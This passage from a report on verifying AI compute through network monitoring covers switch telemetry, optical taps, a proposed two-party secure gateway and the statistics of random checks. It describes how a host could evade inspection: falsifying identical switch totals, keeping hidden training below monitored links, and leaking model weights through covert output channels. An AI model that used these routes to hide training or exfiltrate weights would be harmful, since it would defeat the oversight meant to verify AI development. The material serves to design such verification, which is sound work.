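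The table's last column shows the main weakness of these comparisons. If all three switches report 60 terabytes, their reports satisfy every rule but omit 30 terabytes. An outside attacker who controlled one switch would find this difficult, but the host owns all three and could load the same altered program on each. Agreement among switches with the same owner, even a hundred of them, may therefore be little better evidence than a single switch's report.

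The comparisons still have some value because the host would have to keep the false totals consistent across the network cards, leaves and spines, through every fault and change of route, for as long as the hidden work continued. A single true measurement from outside the host's control could also expose the whole set of false totals. If the inspector measured 90 terabytes on either cable in the example, all three switches' reports would be in doubt.

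### Finding devices and traffic that are missing from the records

Comparing the INT hop count with the packet's time to live can reveal a device that forwarded a packet without adding a record. For this check, the INT specification assumes that every device on the path lowers the time to live, which routers do but simpler switches and cable repeaters do not. The host's equipment also writes both numbers, so the check is better at finding an old or badly configured switch than one the host wants to conceal.

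The inspector can also compare the totals with the declared work. If a training run declared for 2,048 GPUs produces almost no traffic on the leaf switches, it may be using another path or may not be running at all. More traffic than the declared run should produce suggests additional work. This comparison does not depend on how many switches the host has falsified, as long as the host cannot invent a declaration to fit the false totals.

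Krebs and colleagues show how precise such predictions can be under favorable conditions. Training repeats the same exchange at every step, and switches that route each packet separately spread the exchange almost evenly over the spines. If a sender transmits *d* bytes, there are *s* spines, and *f* of them have a failed link to the sender's or receiver's leaf, each remaining spine should carry

*d* / (*s* − *f*)

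In the 70-billion-parameter example, a GPU sends about 8.6 gigabytes per step. With 32 spines, each should carry about 269 megabytes of that. If a link to one spine has failed, each of the other 31 should carry about 277 megabytes. FlowPulse compares predictions like these with the bytes that arrive at each leaf. In simulations of a network with 16 spines and 32 leaves, it reliably detected faults that affected as little as 1 percent of a link's traffic.

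An inspector could not expect to match FlowPulse's accuracy. FlowPulse measures one exchange per step, which the training software labels and the switches prioritize over other traffic. The host controls both the labels and the priorities, so an inspector would have to predict all the traffic on a link. Borzyk's measurements suggest this would work fairly well for gradient exchanges but badly for tensor-parallel and expert-parallel traffic. The inspector would not notice hidden traffic smaller than the prediction error.

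Detecting traffic that never reaches a declared switch requires physical evidence. Inspectors would have to trace cables, look for undeclared network equipment, and then watch the racks or seal them against later changes. Cankaya argues that physically separate networks for training, storage and management would simplify this work, because inspectors would have fewer paths to cover.

### Measurements that the host does not control

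Network taps can provide a measurement that does not depend on the host's switches. The simplest kind is a passive optical splitter, a piece of glass fiber that diverts a fixed share of the light in a cable to a second fiber. It has no electronics, needs no power, adds practically no delay and cannot change the traffic. The inspector's own equipment at the end of the second fiber can count bytes, read addresses or calculate hashes.

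The splitter weakens the original signal, and fast optical links can tolerate little loss. Engineers measure this loss in decibels, a logarithmic unit, so successive losses add. By Cankaya's figures, a 100-meter link of single-mode fiber with four connectors loses about 1.4 decibels. A splitter that diverts a tenth of the light adds roughly 0.8. The total loss allowed on a common type of 400-gigabit link can be as low as 2.7 decibels, which leaves about half a decibel to spare.

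That may be enough for a typical link but not for the worst ones. Cankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centers showing that some links already received much less light than others, and expects that losing even half a decibel would measurably increase the failure rate. Diverting only a twentieth of the light would weaken the link's signal less, but would also leave less light for the inspector's receiver. The diverted light would probably need amplification at the next generation of link speeds.

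Many shorter links use multimode fiber, which has thinner margins and no suitable amplifier. Cankaya estimates that using single-mode fiber and matching transceivers instead would add about 1 percent to the total cost of an existing data center, or about 0.1 percent if the owner chose them when ordering.

#### Gateways for the outside links

A passive tap records whatever passes, but permitted traffic can carry hidden information, for example in header fields that normally contain random values or in the timing of packets. On the links between a data center and the outside world, a device called an active warden can remove most of this information by receiving each packet and sending out a cleaned version.

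According to Cankaya and colleagues, Xing and colleagues built a warden on a programmable switch in 2020 that handled 100 gigabits per second and tracked 200,000 connections at once. At around 200 bytes per connection, that takes about 40 megabytes of memory. But this warden, like other early ones, was meant for a single owner who trusted it. An inspector could not be sure that a warden run by the host removed anything, and the host would worry about what the inspector might add if the inspector ran it instead.

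The Secure Gateway Device that Cankaya and colleagues propose is a warden for two parties that distrust each other. It would stand at the edge of the data center, usually just after the point where the host decrypts traffic from outside, and would process packets in four steps:

1. The host's and the inspector's equipment each choose a random number and commit to it before revealing it. The device combines the two, so neither party controls the result.
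2. The device uses these shared random numbers to overwrite header fields that need unpredictable values. It sets unused fields to zero.
3. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most of the information in their timing.
4. It calculates a hash of the packets' contents and sends only the hash to the inspector.

Optical splitters before and after each stage let both sides check the results with their own equipment, so neither has to trust the other's processors. The inspector can later pick some hashes at random. The host must then bring the matching contents to a secure facility, which repeats the calculations and checks whether the declared work explains them.

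The gateway monitors only what enters and leaves the building, so it would not replace switch telemetry. It could make it hard to get the results of hidden work out of the building, but it would not directly show that GPUs inside were training an undeclared model. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design and a simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second, and they still want to test the design on hardware.

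They also estimate how much information might escape. The largest remaining channel is the slight unpredictability of a model's outputs, which makes it hard to check that every word is the one the declared model would have produced. For a cluster of 200,000 GPUs working only on inference, they put the worst case at about 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Methods that make inference exactly repeatable could greatly shrink this channel.

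| Device | What it does to the traffic | Suitable links | Whose equipment must be trusted | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive splitter | Copies some of the light and changes nothing | Outside links and optical links inside | The inspector trusts its own receiver, and the host can check the receiver's output | Splitters are ordinary products, but their use on AI training links needs testing |
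| Switch-based warden | Rewrites header fields | Outside links | Both sides trust whoever runs the switch | Prototype at 100 gigabits per second |
| Secure Gateway Device | Rewrites headers, resets timing and hashes contents | Outside links | Each side trusts only its own processors | Design and software simulation |

#### What taps would cost

Outside links are cheap to tap because they carry little traffic. Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 GPUs serving a language model sends less than one gigabit per second to the outside world. A facility with 200,000 GPUs would send about 600 gigabits per second. Even at 100 times that rate, about 300 transceivers at $450 each and 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each would be enough to tap the links. Together they would cost $885,000, just under 0.01 percent of the roughly $9.3 billion it cost to build xAI's Colossus 1, a facility of this size.

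Inside the data center, the estimates range from about 0.2 to 1.5 percent of its total cost:

| Links | What the taps could record | Estimated share of data center cost |
|---|---|---|
| Outside links | Requests, answers and administrators' connections | Less than 0.01% |
| Storage network | Which models and datasets are loaded, and when checkpoints are saved | About 0.3–0.5% |
| Links between 256-GPU units | Random samples of gradients and other exchanges | About 0.2% |
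| Optical links within those units | Samples of more local exchanges | Up to about 1.5% |
| Copper links | Exchanges within a rack | No reliable estimate |

These are rough estimates of the price of parts and do not include guards, cameras or the other physical security needed to stop someone from running a cable around a tap. The German exchange operator Deutsche Börse has installed dozens of FPGA devices that record trading traffic with precise timestamps. This offers some reassurance about the technology, although traders cannot rebuild the exchange's network as a host could rebuild its own.

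Copper links are the largest gap. A copper tap has to receive the electrical signal, convert it to digital form and send it on. Besides the tapswitch, Cankaya considers adding a tap to a retimer, a chip that restores a weakened signal partway along a cable. Current retimers delay each signal by about 60 nanoseconds, and their manufacturers would have to add an output for the monitoring data. Like the tapswitch, this option would take at least a year to prepare.

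Copper also connects more GPUs with each generation. NVIDIA plans to follow its 72-GPU racks with a version called NVL576. Google's TPU pods, which use optical links that are unusually hard to split, can contain more than 9,000 accelerators. Cankaya warns that an entire training run for a leading model could take place inside one such pod, without its traffic crossing a tap on the links between pods.

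Baker and colleagues list network taps as one of six possible layers of verification, but say that taps pose technical, logistical and security challenges, and that the strongest versions would require redesigned hardware next to the AI chips. They expect that a determined host could get around taps and other monitoring devices until much more research has been done.

### Could a few taps make switch telemetry credible?

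An inspector may not need to measure every link all the time. The host's switches could report totals for all links, and the inspector's taps could check a random selection. If a fraction *p* of the reports is false and the inspector checks *k* of them, the probability that every checked report is true is (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The probability of finding at least one false report is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

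Cankaya and colleagues consider a case in which 0.1 percent of records are false. With 3,200 random checks, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.999<sup>3,200</sup>, or about 96 percent. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the number of checks, so a larger data center does not necessarily need more checks.

| Share of reports that are false | Chance of detection with 3,200 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
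|---|---|---|
| 1% | Almost 100% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 96% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 27% | About 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 3% | About 300,000 |

The formula assumes that a check always reveals a false report. If a check does so only half the time, 3,200 checks have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a host that falsifies 0.1 percent of its reports. The inspector must also choose which reports to check at random, and the host must commit to its reports before it learns which ones were chosen.

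Cankaya's proposal for internal links could meet these conditions. Every link would have a splitter, and an optical switch would connect one splitter at a time to the inspector's FPGA. For 256 links, the equipment would cost about $25,000. Cankaya intends the equipment to capture samples of gradients, which the inspector would compare with the declared training run. It could also count bytes, which is simpler.

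The example cluster could be divided into 16 units of 256 GPUs. Each unit would have its own optical switch and 256 links between leaves and spines. The equipment would cost about $400,000, roughly 0.2 percent of the cluster's estimated price of $192 million. Suppose each unit measures one random link every hour, and the host signs the hourly total for every link before the inspector reveals which links were measured. The inspector would make 384 checks per day and reach 3,200 in a little over eight days.

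Falsifying 0.1 percent of the hourly totals would be equivalent to hiding the traffic on about four of the 4,096 links, but a large hidden job would affect many more. Suppose the host declares 1,024 GPUs for a chatbot but secretly uses them to train the 70-billion-parameter model as 32 replicas, which exchange gradients only every 500 steps to reduce traffic. Each leaf has two replicas and would send about 270 gigabytes to the next leaf in the ring at every exchange. Spread over 64 links and averaged over time, this comes to about 7 gigabytes per link per hour. The declared chatbot would produce at most 3 gigabytes.

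If the host then reported the true totals, they would be more than twice what the chatbot could account for. If it reported false totals, they would affect a quarter of all the links between leaves and spines, and 11 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. The inspector makes 16 checks per hour.

Byte counts alone would not be enough, because the host could report the correct total for a link but attribute the bytes to the wrong group of machines. The inspector's FPGA should therefore also read addresses, which uses little of its capacity. The host writes those addresses, so the inspector would still need to know which servers are connected to which leaf.

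Faulty counters would cause false alarms. If hardware faults made 0.1 percent of an honest host's hourly totals wrong, 384 checks per day would find a wrong total about every two or three days. The inspector could then leave the tap on the suspicious link and check its neighbors. A fault would probably stay with one port or switch, while a hidden job would produce errors on all the leaf switches it used. The parties would have to agree in advance how large a difference counts as an error and how many errors justify a closer inspection.

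The host would also have to accept splitters that copy its gradients to the inspector's equipment. It could insist that the equipment output only totals, and check that output with its own splitter. The host might still refuse splitters inside the cluster and allow them only on the outside links, where they could not be used to check the internal totals.

A shortage of optical switches could delay a worldwide system. Cankaya cites an estimate of about 15 million H100-equivalent chips in use, which would require roughly 58,600 switches at one per 256 chips. Manufacturers produced only about 10,000 in 2023. Inspectors could start with fewer switches and move them between units. They would make fewer checks per day but could still choose them at random, which is what makes the checks effective.

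Even this combination would miss some activity. Splitters on the links between leaves and spines would not capture traffic that stays below one leaf switch, or any traffic on copper links inside a rack. A hidden job small enough to fit in one rack might therefore leave every total on the monitored links correct. Random checks would also miss an undeclared cable, because the inspector can only choose from the links on its list.
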